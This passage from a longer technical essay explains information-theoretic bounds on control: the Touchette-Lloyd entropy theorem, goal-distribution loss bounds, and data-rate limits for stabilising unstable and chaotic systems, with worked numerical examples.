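For example, the agent with the half-dial sensor has two actions, "leave it" and "turn it four steps", which sort the starting positions into two groups of four. Each group has 2 bits of entropy, and neither action changes that. But the turn moves the upper group onto the same four positions as the lower group, so the third bit of uncertainty, about which group the dial started in, no longer affects where it ends up.

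### Controlling a single bit

*Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) describes a railway signalman who must set a junction according to which of two tracks the next train is on. If both tracks are equally busy, the signalman needs one bit of information per train. Eight equally busy tracks require three bits, and if every train comes along the same track, the signalman needs none.

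The simplest mathematical case also has two states and two actions. The initial state X is a bit, and the agent can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action sends 0 and 1 to the same state, so B = 0. A blind agent that always takes the same action leaves the entropy unchanged, and one that flips at random can increase it. For example, if the bit is 0 with probability 0.9, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and flipping it with probability 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit.

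Suppose an agent can read the bit and flips it whenever it is 1. The outcome is then always 0, so the entropy falls by H(X), which equals the information the agent used. The theorem holds with equality in this case, so no smaller limit could be correct in general.

Now suppose the sensor gives the wrong reading a fraction e of the time. The agent still flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, so the outcome is 0 when the reading is right and 1 when it is wrong. If e is 0.1, the outcome has 0.47 bits of entropy. If 0 and 1 start out equally likely, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, which equals I(X;A), so the agent still reaches the limit. A sensor that is always wrong reduces entropy as much as a perfect one, because the bit then always ends at 1.

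The result changes if the bit is 1 only one time in ten and the sensor is still wrong one time in ten. Half of the sensor's readings of 1 are then false, so the agent creates as many 1s as it removes. Its actions carry 0.21 bits of information about the initial state, but the entropy does not fall.

### When an agent reaches the limit

Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy reduction it achieves over blind control, divided by the information it gathers. The controller of the evenly distributed bit has an efficiency of 1, and the controller of the rarely-1 bit has an efficiency of 0. The proof loses something at only two steps, and the total loss is

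[B − (H(X|A) − H(Y|A))] + I(Y;A)

The agent therefore reaches the limit if every action achieves the full blind reduction B on the states that trigger it and the outcome is independent of the action. The rarely-1 bit fails the second condition. A final value of 1 makes it much more likely that the agent flipped the bit, so I(Y;A) is 0.21 bits, which accounts for the whole loss.

A better policy can sometimes remove this loss without a better sensor. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from its target by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer has an independent error with the same distribution. The reading carries half a bit about the true temperature. A controller that corrects by the full measured deviation cancels the real deviation but adds the thermometer's error, so the standard deviation stays at 1 degree and the entropy does not fall.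 Correcting by half the measured deviation reduces the standard deviation to 0.71 degrees and the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd found that, in general, the controller reaches the limit if it corrects by the measured deviation times P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the real deviation and N is the variance of the thermometer's error.

No policy can remove the uncertainty that unreliable actions add. A blind policy cannot reduce the entropy of the dial that slips, so B = 0, and the theorem would allow an agent with perfect sight to remove all 3 bits. But the slip leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows the starting position and the action. Touchette and Lloyd call the smallest such uncertainty the control loss, and H(Y) cannot fall below it. For noisy systems, we should calculate both limits and use the stricter one.

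### The five-bit matching game

In the one-bit case, the theorem gives the exact amount of information the agent used, but it often gives much less than the agent used. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, X, at random, and the agent then submits its own string, A. If A matches X, the computer's output, Y, is 00000. Otherwise, Y is X.

If the agent always submits 11111, the computer sends both 11111 and 00000 to 00000 and leaves every other string unchanged. No single action sends more than two strings to the same output, so B = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A blind policy achieves this full bit only if the computer picks just 11111 and 00000, equally often. When all 32 strings are equally likely, the best blind policy lowers the entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94.

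Now suppose the agent sees the first four bits, copies them and guesses that the fifth is 1. This guess is right for the sixteen strings that end in 1, which all become 00000. The other sixteen stay as they are, and one of those is already 00000. The output is therefore 00000 with probability 17/32, and each of the fifteen other strings that end in 0 has probability 1/32. This leaves 2.83 bits of entropy, a reduction of 2.17 bits.

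From this reduction alone, one could conclude that I(X;A) is at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits. Its true value is 4 bits, because the agent's string reveals the first four bits of the computer's string.

There are two ways to get closer. The first is to stop at step 3 of the proof, before replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y). Rearranging that step gives

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y|A) − B

For fifteen of the agent's sixteen possible strings, two outputs are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For the other string, 00001, the output is always 00000. So H(Y|A) is 15/16 of a bit, and the agent must have at least 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits of information. But we now have to observe the agent's actions, and if we can also match each action with its initial state, we may as well calculate I(X;A) directly. The formula is useful when we have records of actions and outcomes and know the initial distribution, but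 cannot tell which initial state belonged to which run.

The second way is to change the test so that the computer picks only strings that end in 1. The agent then always guesses correctly, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, which shows that the agent's actions carry at least 3 bits about X in this test. Adding 00000 to the list raises this lower bound slightly, to log₂ 17 − 1 ≈ 3.09 bits, and no other initial distribution gives a higher one.

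The table repeats the calculation for agents that see the first few bits and guess that the rest are 1. The last three columns give the information, in bits, that we can infer from the theorem.

| Bits seen | Entropy left, all strings equally likely | From that entropy alone | Using H(Y\|A) | From the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
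| 3 | 4.11 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the ordinary test, an agent that sees three of the five bits reduces the entropy by only 0.89 bits. A blind policy can achieve a reduction of 1 bit from some other initial distribution, so the test doesn't show that the agent sees anything. A poor test can therefore miss most of what an agent knows. Anyone using the theorem to look for hidden information should try many initial distributions, especially ones on which the agent does unusually well.

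### Why the blind term covers every initial distribution

The theorem would be false if it gave both policies the same initial distribution. That version would be more natural, because it seems unfair to compare an agent that faces 32 equally likely strings with a blind policy that faces only two. It would also be more useful, because in the matching game it would replace the 1 bit for B with 0.06.

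A harsher version of the game shows why. A match still produces 00000, but after a mismatch the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer picks only between 01010 and 10101, with equal probability. An agent that can tell which string the computer picked always matches it, so 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy.

The best a blind policy can do is submit one of the two strings every time. It matches half the time. Otherwise, the output could be any of 31 strings, so the final entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits. The blind policy therefore raises the entropy by 2.48 bits. The natural version would limit the sighted agent's entropy reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, so the entropy would have to rise by at least 1.48 bits, but it actually falls by 1 bit.

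The natural version fails at step 2 of the proof. After we sort the runs by action, each group starts from a single known string, not from an even mixture of two. A blind policy that starts from a known string can always match it and keep the entropy at zero, so the reduction is zero. The proof needs this comparison. No blind policy can achieve a larger reduction in this game from any start, so B = 0. The theorem then allows a reduction of 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is exactly what the agent achieves.

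The common description of the theorem, that each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction, is correct only if "extra" means beyond B. Compared with the best blind policy facing the same two strings, the agent gained 3.48 bits of entropy reduction from one bit of information. In systems where mistakes do a lot of harm, the gain over a blind policy can be much larger than one bit per bit of information.

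In his thesis, Touchette discusses a particle in a box that seems to violate the theorem, but the violation disappears once the blind term is defined properly. In their 2000 paper, Touchette and Lloyd described this term only as the largest entropy decrease that open-loop control can obtain. They specified in their 2004 paper that the maximum is taken over all initial distributions.

The proof does allow B to be restricted to initial distributions over the states that can occur in the test, because the distributions P(x|a) never include any other state. In the original matching game, if the computer picks only strings that end in 1, it never picks 00000, and no action sends two of the remaining strings to the same output. The restricted B is therefore zero, and the agent that sees four bits must have at least 4 − 0 = 4 bits of information, which is the exact answer. In practice, leaving out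 states that dissipate entropy may help more than any other change to the test.

### Where the theorem is no help

The theorem can't show that an agent sensed the state if the dynamics are dissipative, meaning they send many states to the same outcome whatever the agent does. If a spring pulls the dial to 0, B is 3 bits, which is the most entropy any agent can remove from eight positions. Touchette and Lloyd noted that controllers need information only when their actions are not dissipative. Touchette's example is a toaster, which toasts and ejects bread without sensing its surroundings.

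Even one dissipative action is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the plain dial has a reset button that sends every position to 0, but an agent ignores the button, reads the dial and turns it back to 0 by hand. Its actions carry 3 bits of information. But a blind agent could have pressed the button, so B is 3 bits and the theorem does not show that the agent used any information.

The blind action may also have nothing to do with the agent's goal. Suppose a robot finds 100 books in random order and alphabetizes them. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so the entropy falls by 525 bits, and the robot must have learned a great deal about where the books were. Burning the books would also leave a single outcome, if we count all ash as the same. If the robot could start a fire, B is at least 525 bits and the theorem no longer shows that it looked at the books. The sorted shelf and the pile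 of ash have the same entropy, so any limit on progress toward a chosen goal needs a different measure.

If we can observe the agent's actions, we can partly fix the problem in the reset button and fire examples. The proof uses only actions that the agent actually takes, so we can leave the others out when we calculate B. Without the button, B is zero for the dial and the theorem gives the correct 3 bits. This does not help with the spring, where every action has the same dissipative effect. Nor does it help when we can see only the initial and final states, since the robot may have burned things in between.

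Finally, an agent can have information and not use it. In the matching game, an agent that sees all five bits could submit the opposite of each one. The computer's string could be worked out from the agent's, so I(X;A) would be 5 bits, but the two strings would never match and the entropy would stay at 5 bits. An agent also can't reduce the entropy if its actions have no effect on the system. A small entropy reduction therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks information, though a large one can show that it has some.

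I(X;A) also doesn't include knowledge that never affects the agent's actions. Suppose an agent reads the dial's exact position but only leaves the dial alone or turns it four steps, depending on which half it is in. The agent has 3 bits in memory, but only 1 bit affects its actions. The theorem can give a minimum for what an agent knows, but not a maximum. It also doesn't show how the agent got its knowledge. If someone rigs the spins and lists them in advance, an agent that follows the list has as much mutual information with the dial as one that looks at it.

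## Bounding progress toward a chosen goal

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem limits how predictable an agent can make an outcome, but not how well the agent can reach a particular goal. John Wentworth, who restated utility maximization as shortening a description, asked whether a similar rule holds for goals, so that each bit an agent observes allows at most one extra bit of optimization.

Wentworth measured optimization by how much choice the agent has. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal, observes part of the world, and acts. Someone who sees only the outcome then tries to work out the goal. The number of bits of optimization is the maximum mutual information between the goal and the outcome. This is the capacity of a channel in which the sender (the agent) can see some of the noise but the receiver cannot.

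The simplest example fits the conjecture. Let the outcome be 1 if the agent's action bit differs from a hidden random bit, and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the hidden bit has no influence, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does. An agent that sees the hidden bit can force either outcome, so observing one bit lets it choose one bit.

### A password that unlocks a million bits

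Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a message of a million bits, but only if the agent also submits the right 50-bit password, which is random. After a wrong password the output is all zeros. A blind agent guesses correctly once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so its capacity is

1,000,000 / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

or about a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits. It observed 50 bits and gained 20,000 bits of choice for each one.

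Most of the gain in capacity comes from the last few bits of the password. An agent that knows part of the password has to guess the rest, so each further bit it knows doubles its capacity. Knowing 30 bits raises the capacity to only about one bit, and learning the fiftieth adds 500,000 bits of capacity.

A smaller example from the same discussion involves only one observed bit. The agent submits an n-bit number. The output is that number if its last bit equals a hidden bit, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can't see the hidden bit matches it half the time, so its capacity is about n/2 bits. An agent that sees the hidden bit can write its message in the first n − 1 bits and set the last bit to match. With n = 1,000, observing one bit raises the capacity from about 500 bits to 999.

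Wentworth suspected that one observed bit could do little more than double the capacity, while a commenter saw no reason to expect any limit. Wentworth was roughly right. A blind agent can always act as if the hidden bit were 0, or as if it were 1, and it will be right half the time. The receiver doesn't know whether the guess was right, but this costs at most one bit, since one bit is all the receiver is missing. If both values of the hidden bit are equally likely, it follows that

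sighted capacity ≤ 2 × (blind capacity + 1)

For k hidden bits, the same argument replaces the factor of 2 with 2ᵏ and the 1 with k. One bit can therefore allow an enormous amount of choice only if a blind agent already has a lot of choice.

### Leverage depends on how the world is arranged

Some readers thought the password example was artificial, because a short phrase does not seem able to have such large effects in the world as a whole. Another commenter replied that small amounts of knowledge often do have huge effects, as when chemists learned which catalyst to use to make ammonia for fertilizer. But that is knowledge of the laws of nature, which hold everywhere, and a chemist still has to find out which tank contains the right gas. A third commenter mentioned that a little extra training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, arguably because the raw model already had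 some small probability of producing an assistant's answers.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, LessWrong, 2023) studies the question in a world made of a single tape of bits. The tape's laws are reversible, like the microscopic laws of physics, so they can move information but never delete it. A lock on this tape compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It can't copy the agent's bit onto the target, because that would erase the target's original value.

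The lock takes three operations, each of which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1. It also needs two spare bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1. Afterwards the spare bits record whether the comparison succeeded, so the lock cannot use them again until something resets them. In this model, dr s calls the spare bits fuel.

The agent must also know how the lock works. On a tape of about a billion bits, naming one position takes 30 bits. Each operation involves three positions, so it takes 90 bits to specify, and describing the whole lock takes 270 bits, although the lock moves only one bit into place. With a more powerful operation that involves four positions, describing a lock for a million-bit message by listing every swap would take 120 million bits. But if the message and the target are both unbroken blocks, a short loop of about 140 bits can replace the list. Laws of nature are regular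 in much the same way, so people can use them without learning a separate rule for every atom.

One commenter objected that a stolen 40-bit password for a game account is powerful only because the thief already knows how the game works. The reply was that the uncompressed rules always contain more bits than the agent controls, but a thief does not need to read the game's source code. On this account, there is no general limit on how much control a single bit can unlock, but the world must already contain a suitable lock. If the agent doesn't know some of the laws, unknown operations gradually scramble the bits it relies on. On a million-bit tape where 1% of the operations are unknown, half of the bits the agent knows become unreliable after about 69 million operations.

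### Why the entropy bound still holds

The password example is consistent with the one-for-one limit on entropy reduction because the two results measure different things. In Wentworth's example, a wrong password always produces zeros. A blind agent almost always enters a wrong password, which makes the outcome almost perfectly predictable even though the agent has almost no choice over what happens.

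To compare them, suppose the lock guards a million random bits. An agent that knows the password can reset them all to zero, and a wrong password leaves them unchanged. The informed agent removes a million bits of entropy, but its actions carry only 50 bits of information about the initial state.

The theorem allows this because B, the best blind reduction from any initial distribution, is also a million bits. If the password is always the same, a blind agent that always submits it clears the contents every time. The limit is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which the informed agent does not exceed. If the password is random, the best blind policy removes only about a billionth of a bit, but the limit does not depend on that figure.

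### A true but empty bound on utility

*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, raises the question of whether a similar result holds for expected utility. If an agent achieves a certain expected utility, must its actions carry some minimum amount of information about the initial state? The obvious inequality is

E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)] ≤ Bᵤ + I(X;A)

where E means the average and Bᵤ is the largest gain in expected utility that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution.

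This is true even without the information term. An agent's expected gain is an average of its gains over pairs of an initial state and an action, so it can't exceed the gain of the best pair. A blind policy achieves that gain every time if it starts from the best pair's state and always takes its action.

Suppose the utility on the spun dial again falls from 7 at position 0 to 0 at position 7. A blind agent that starts at position 7 and turns the dial one step, to position 0, gains 7. A sighted agent that always brings the spun dial to position 0 gains only 3.5 on average, because many spins start at a good position. Since this is less than the blind agent's gain, we cannot use the bound to show that the sighted agent saw anything.

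Utility can be large or small at each position of the dial, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution over positions. A dial at a known position has no entropy to remove, so a blind policy cannot achieve a large entropy reduction by starting from one convenient position.

We can get a useful bound on utility if both agents face the same initial distribution. Take any sighted agent and make a blind copy that chooses each action as often as the original does overall, but without looking at the state. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a small KL divergence give every event a similar probability. If utilities span a range R, it follows that

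sighted utility ≤ best blind utility + R√(I(X;A)/2)

with information in nats. On the dial, this shows that the agent that always reaches 0 has at least 0.72 bits of information. It actually has 3, so the bound is valid but rather weak.

### Information needed to reach a goal distribution

A 2026 result from Dovetail's research fellowship gives a better bound by measuring how far an agent falls short of a goal distribution. Let G(y|x) be the probability that the goal gives to outcome y when the initial state is x, and let P(y|x) be the probability that the agent achieves. The agent's loss is

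L = average over x of D(G(·|x)‖P(·|x))

If the goal is one particular outcome, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time in every state has a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always fails in some possible state has an infinite loss, however well it does in the other states.

Let L₀ be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve on the same initial distribution. If an agent meets the goal perfectly, then

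I(X;A) ≥ L₀

The proof again compares the agent with its blind copy:

1. The mutual information I(X;A) is the average, over initial states, of the KL divergence between the agent's choice of action in that state and the copy's choice.
2. In any one state, the dynamics turn both sets of action probabilities into outcome probabilities. By the data processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence between them.
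3. The agent is perfect, so its outcome probabilities are exactly those of the goal. The average divergence between the two sets of outcomes is therefore the copy's loss.
4. The copy is blind, so its loss is at least L₀. The agent's information must be at least as large.

On the plain dial with position 0 as the goal, a blind agent does best by turning the dial a random number of steps. It succeeds one time in eight from every position, so L₀ is 3 bits, which is exactly what a perfect agent needs. For the password lock, L₀ is 50 bits. The length of the message doesn't affect L₀, because an agent that guesses the password can write a long message as easily as a short one.

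This also solves the problem of the robot that could burn 100 books instead of sorting them. Burning the books doesn't put them in alphabetical order, so a blind robot still has to guess how to rearrange them. L₀ is therefore 525 bits whether or not the robot can burn the books.

The goal can be to act unpredictably. In poker, the best play with a fairly strong hand is often to mix raising, calling and folding, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Suppose a player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and the goal is to raise or call equally often with a strong hand and to raise or fold equally often with a weak one. Without looking at the cards, the player does best by raising half the time, calling a quarter of the time and folding a quarter of the time, which gives a loss of half a bit. Perfect play therefore requires at least half a bit of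 information about the hand. The entropy bound gives no useful limit here, because the action's entropy of 1.5 bits exceeds the player's 1 bit of uncertainty about the hand.

### Allowing for mistakes

Most agents sometimes fail, so we also need a bound for imperfect ones. The bound I(X;A) ≥ L₀ − L, which subtracts the agent's own loss, is false.

One of the fellowship's examples shows why. It rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The goal is to go out suitably equipped. A blind agent does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, so L₀ is 1 bit. An agent that always goes out and makes the right choice 99% of the time in either kind of weather has a loss of 0.014 bits. The tempting formula therefore requires 0.986 bits of information, but the agent's choice carries only 0.919 bits about the weather.

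The fellowship's theorem therefore has a correction term. In nats, it has the form

I(X;A) ≥ L₀ − L − c√L

One valid choice of c, which follows from the same method of proof, is

c = 1.05 + 0.71 × √(average of (ln p(x))²)

where p(x) is the probability of initial state x. For n equally likely states, this is 1.05 + 0.71 ln n.

The proof needs the correction because its third step treats the agent's outcomes as the goal. If the two differ slightly, the copy's divergence from the agent's outcomes may be smaller than its divergence from the goal. The gap between these divergences is bounded because the copy sometimes does what the agent would do in the current state. Each outcome is therefore at least p(x) times as likely for the copy as for the agent, which keeps the logarithms in the proof finite.

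In the umbrella example, c is about 1.54, and the theorem shows that the agent has at least 0.76 bits of information. The entropy bound doesn't show that the agent has any information, because B is 1 bit and the agent, which is right 99% of the time, reduces entropy by only 0.919 bits. B is 1 bit because a blind agent that stays at home always fails, which makes its outcome perfectly predictable.

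The correction still weakens the bound considerably. If the agent's success rate falls to about 87%, the theorem no longer shows that the agent has any information, though it must have nearly half a bit. When the goal is a single outcome, applying the data processing inequality directly to success and failure works better. In the umbrella example, no blind agent can succeed more than half the time, and comparing 99% with 50% gives exactly 0.919 bits. The general theorem is more useful when the goal spreads its probability over several outcomes.

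If we know how often the agent takes each action, we can replace L₀ with the loss of the agent's own blind copy. This loss is never smaller than L₀, so the bound never gets weaker. We can also give the baseline agent some information. On the dial, a baseline agent with the half-dial sensor must still guess among four positions, so its smallest loss is 2 bits. An agent that always reaches 0 must therefore have at least 2 bits of information beyond what the sensor provides.

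### Six faults and five repairs

L₀ is harder to find when several actions can achieve the same goal. In another of the fellowship's examples, an agent looks after a service with six possible faults and five repairs. Suppose the faults are equally likely and the repairs work as follows.

| Fault | Repairs that work |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A or B |
| 3 | B or C |
| 4 | C or D |
| 5 | D |
| 6 | E |

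A blind agent must give every fault some chance of repair, or its loss is infinite. It should probably choose A and D more often than B and C, because nothing else repairs faults 1 and 5. To find the best probabilities, we can start with any policy that uses every action and improve it repeatedly:

1. Give each repair a probability of 1/5.
2. For each fault, add up the probabilities of the repairs that work. This is the policy's current chance of success.
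3. Give each repair a score. For every fault it fixes, take 1 divided by the current chance of success, then add these up and divide by six.
4. Multiply each repair's probability by its score, and return to step 2.

Repairs score higher when they fix faults the current policy often misses. At the start, the chance of success is 1/5 for faults 1, 5 and 6, and 2/5 for the others. Repair A therefore scores (5 + 2.5)/6 = 1.25, and so does D. The other three score 0.83. After one update, A and D have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other three have 1/6 each.

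The loss falls from 1.822 bits to 1.783 after one update and 1.777 after two. It approaches 1.776 bits, the loss when the agent chooses A and D with probability 5/18 each, B and C with probability 5/36 each, and E with probability 1/6. With these probabilities, every score is 1, so another update changes nothing.

An agent that always fixes the service must therefore have at least 1.776 bits of information about the fault. If we record only whether the service works, the entropy bound is much weaker. Repair E leaves five different faults in the same "not working" state, so B is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent removes all 2.58 bits of uncertainty, which shows only that it has at least 0.26 bits of information. If we also record which fault remains, B falls to 1 bit and the entropy bound rises to 1.58 bits, still below the bound from the goal.

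The goal bound is also exact in this case. When two repairs would work, a perfect agent can choose between them at random, in proportion to the best blind policy's probabilities. Its actions then carry exactly 1.776 bits about the fault. An agent that always chooses the same repair for the same fault needs at least 1.92 bits, because its choice carries slightly more information about the fault than the goal requires.

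### Calculating the best blind policy in general

The same method works for any goal distribution and any finite set of outcomes. For each action a, the score becomes the average of

P(y|x,a) / P(y|x)

where we draw the initial state x from its actual distribution and then draw y from the goal G(y|x). The top line is the chance that action a leads to y, and the bottom line is the chance that the current policy does. The method needs every outcome that the goal requires to be possible under at least one action. If we let the baseline agent see a sensor, we run the calculation separately for each reading.

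The calculation never increases the loss. If it starts with equal probabilities for m actions, then after t updates the loss is at most (log₂ m)/(t + 1) bits above the minimum. This bound can be much larger than the actual error. For the five repairs, it is 0.77 bits after two updates, while the actual error is about 0.001 bits. The scores give a tighter bound, because the remaining error is never more than log₂ of the largest score. After two updates the largest score is 1.025, so the error is at most 0.036 bits and L₀ must be at least 1.74 bits.

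William Richardson and Leon Lucy discovered the algorithm independently, and the fellowship's contribution was to use it for this bound. The algorithm gives the method a practical advantage over the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, where finding B can require searching over every initial distribution. Here we need only the dynamics, the goal and the distribution of initial states. If we know that the agent always succeeds, we do not need to see its actions.

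When a good blind action is available, the theorem can still show little of what an agent knows. Suppose an agent sorts pictures of cats and dogs, which are equally common, and can either label a picture itself or accept an existing label that is right 99% of the time. Accepting the label requires no information about the picture, so L₀ is only 0.014 bits. An agent that looks at every picture and labels them all correctly has 1 bit of information, but the theorem shows almost none of it. The dial's reset button had a similar effect, but here the blind action does almost achieve the goal.

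If we can prevent the agent from accepting existing labels, L₀ rises to 1 bit. The calculation allows for restrictions like this, but the new bound applies only if the agent performs well under them. In the fellowship's example, an agent reliably solves a Rubik's cube. If we forbid it to turn one face clockwise, it can still turn that face anticlockwise three times, which has the same effect. If the agent now gets stuck on more than 90% of attempts, it probably understood less about the cube than its earlier success suggested.

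### Knowing how the world works

Everything above concerns information about the initial state. To use that information, an agent also has to choose actions that suit the dynamics. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could detect knowledge of the dynamics. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved such a theorem for agents that maximize reward over time.

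Their environment has n states and m possible actions in each. Every action has fixed probabilities of leading to each state, and we start with no idea what these are, so all possible sets of probabilities count equally. The agent sees the current state and always responds to it with the same action. Some states give more reward than others, and the agent's policy earns the most reward possible, whether we use a total over a fixed time, a long-run average or a sum that counts later rewards for less. Learning which policy is optimal then gives us exactly

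n log₂ m bits

about the environment.

There are mⁿ possible policies, since the agent picks one of m actions in each of n states. If a policy is optimal in some environment and we swap the effects of two actions in one state, the policy with the same swap is optimal in the new environment. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal leaves 1/mⁿ of the environments, just as learning the dial's position leaves 1/8 of the possibilities.

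The result is 3 bits for three states and two actions, and 2,000 bits for 1,000 states and four actions. Those 2,000 bits are a small part of a full description of the larger environment, which would need almost 4 million independent probabilities. Earlier theorems of this kind recovered nearly the whole environment, but they assumed an agent that could achieve many different goals. Harwood and colleagues need only one reward function, so it makes sense that they recover less.

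The result also depends on the observer's initial ignorance. Writing the policy down takes n log₂ m bits, which is also how much an observer learns on being told that this policy is optimal. Consider a machine that takes action 1 in every state. This policy is best in one environment out of mⁿ, so an observer who learns that it is optimal in the machine's environment gains the full n log₂ m bits, even if the machine has never observed anything and its designer chose the rule by luck. To show that an agent has learned the dynamics, we would have to change them and check whether its policy changes to match.

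## Finding the information rate needed to hold a state

So far the agent has acted only once. A dial in a vibrating machine does not stay at 0 after an agent sets it there, and a broom balanced on a palm starts to fall as soon as the hand stops moving. To hold a state, an agent has to keep observing and correcting, so we need to know how many bits it uses per step or per second.

### Keeping up with an unstable system

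Suppose a number quadruples at every step, and an agent tries to keep it near zero by adding or subtracting any amount. If the agent knows only that the number lies in an interval of width 1, then one step later that interval has width 4. Adding or subtracting moves the interval but does not shrink it. To get back to a width of 1, the agent has to learn which quarter of the interval contains the number, which takes 2 bits. This happens at every step, so the agent needs at least 2 bits per step to keep the number near zero.

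The data rate theorem extends this to any linear system, where the dynamics multiply the state along each of several directions by a fixed factor λ. The agent needs at least

R = Σ log₂ |λ|

bits per step, where the sum covers only the directions that do not shrink. If one direction quadruples, another doubles and a third halves, R is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The halving direction needs no attention, but it does not make the other two any easier to control.

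*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that tracks the entropy of the state along its growing directions, given everything the agent has observed. Each step stretches the range of possible states, which adds R bits of entropy, and each observation removes as many bits as it carries. The agent's action doesn't change the entropy, because the agent knows what it did and can allow for it. If the observations carry fewer than R bits per step on average, the entropy grows without limit, and so does the agent's error. Random disturbances can only add uncertainty, so R is still a minimum when the system is noisy.

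The theorem can also rule out a sensor before anyone designs a controller for it. Suppose a gauge's signal is limited to values from −3 to 3, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. The variance of a reading is then at most 9 + 1 = 10, and a formula derived by Li and colleagues limits the gauge to ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits per step. Holding the quadrupling number takes at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits per step, so no agent can hold it indefinitely with this gauge, however it processes the readings.

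A sensor that passes this test may still not be good enough, because the theorem is about entropy and an engineer usually wants a small average error. A distribution with two narrow peaks far apart can have low entropy and a large error. For example, suppose a sensor shows how far the number is from zero but not on which side. Someone who only watches the number may receive plenty of bits and still have two candidates, and the distance between them quadruples at every step. An agent that can push the number would find out the side from how its distance from zero changes. Li and colleagues prove that, in a system without disturbances, the average error shrinks to zero if the information rate exceeds R by a certain margin and the agent's uncertainty meets some regularity conditions. The margin depends on how far that uncertainty departs from a normal distribution, and it is zero for linear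 sensors with normally distributed noise.

### From information to messages

If a sensor has to send its readings to the agent as messages, the number of bits sent can exceed the information used. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a number that grows by a factor of a at each step and also suffers random disturbances. If the sensor must choose from the same number of possible messages every time, that number must be at least one more than the whole-number part of a. A number that quadruples at each step therefore needs five possible messages, because four would only just cancel the growth and leave no capacity to correct the disturbances. If the messages can vary in length, an average of about 2 bits is enough.

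Controlling a number that grows by half at each step requires only 0.58 bits of information per step, and one-bit messages are enough. Suppose the number starts within 4 of zero and no disturbance exceeds 1 in size. Each message gives only the number's sign. After the number grows, it is within 6 of zero. The agent then moves it 3 towards zero, which leaves it within 3. The disturbance adds at most 1, so the number is again within 4.

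This scheme fails if a disturbance pushes the number out of range, because the agent would not notice. In the paper's solution, an occasional message indicates whether the number is still in range. If it isn't, the agent stops correcting and the sensor tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the number. One bit per step is still enough if very large disturbances are sufficiently rare.

For more complicated systems, including nonlinear ones, Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, compare message lengths with directed information. At each step, this counts what the agent's new action reveals about the states so far, beyond what its earlier actions had already revealed. Let F be the smallest directed information per step that achieves a given level of performance. The messages must then average at least F bits, and over a long run some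 scheme needs little more than

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2

bits. When F is 2 bits, this allows up to 6.4, so F is only a rough guide. When F is 100 bits, it allows 108.7. The proof shows that a suitable scheme exists, but not how to build one that would be practical.

### Controlling chaos

The logistic map is a simple rule that can produce chaos:

x′ = r·x·(1 − x)

Here x is between 0 and 1, and r is a parameter. At r = 3.7825, two trajectories that start almost together soon become unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate. It is the average, over the steps of a long trajectory, of the logarithm of the factor by which the map stretches a very small gap. With base-2 logarithms, the exponent at this value of r is 0.59 bits per step, so small gaps grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step.

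The map also has a fixed point, x = 0.7356, which it sends to itself. A trajectory that starts exactly there would stay, but any small error grows. Touchette and Lloyd considered an agent that holds x near this point by slightly changing r whenever x drifts. If every available setting is chaotic, even the best blind policy lets the entropy rise by the smallest Lyapunov exponent at each step. The blind term B in their theorem is therefore negative, and an agent that keeps the entropy steady must make up the difference:

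I(X;A) ≥ smallest Lyapunov exponent

This also limits how precisely the agent can control x. If the exponent is 0.59 bits, an agent that keeps x within some interval has to measure x to within about two-thirds of that interval's width.

Touchette and Lloyd then simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four settings. Without control, the entropy rose steadily until the trajectories had spread over nearly the whole range, but it fell quickly once they switched on the controller. When the sensor rounded x to the nearest point of a grid, the controlled interval came close to the theoretical limit. When the sensor had normally distributed noise, x varied much more than this limit. They attributed this to the controller mixing the sensor's noise into the state.

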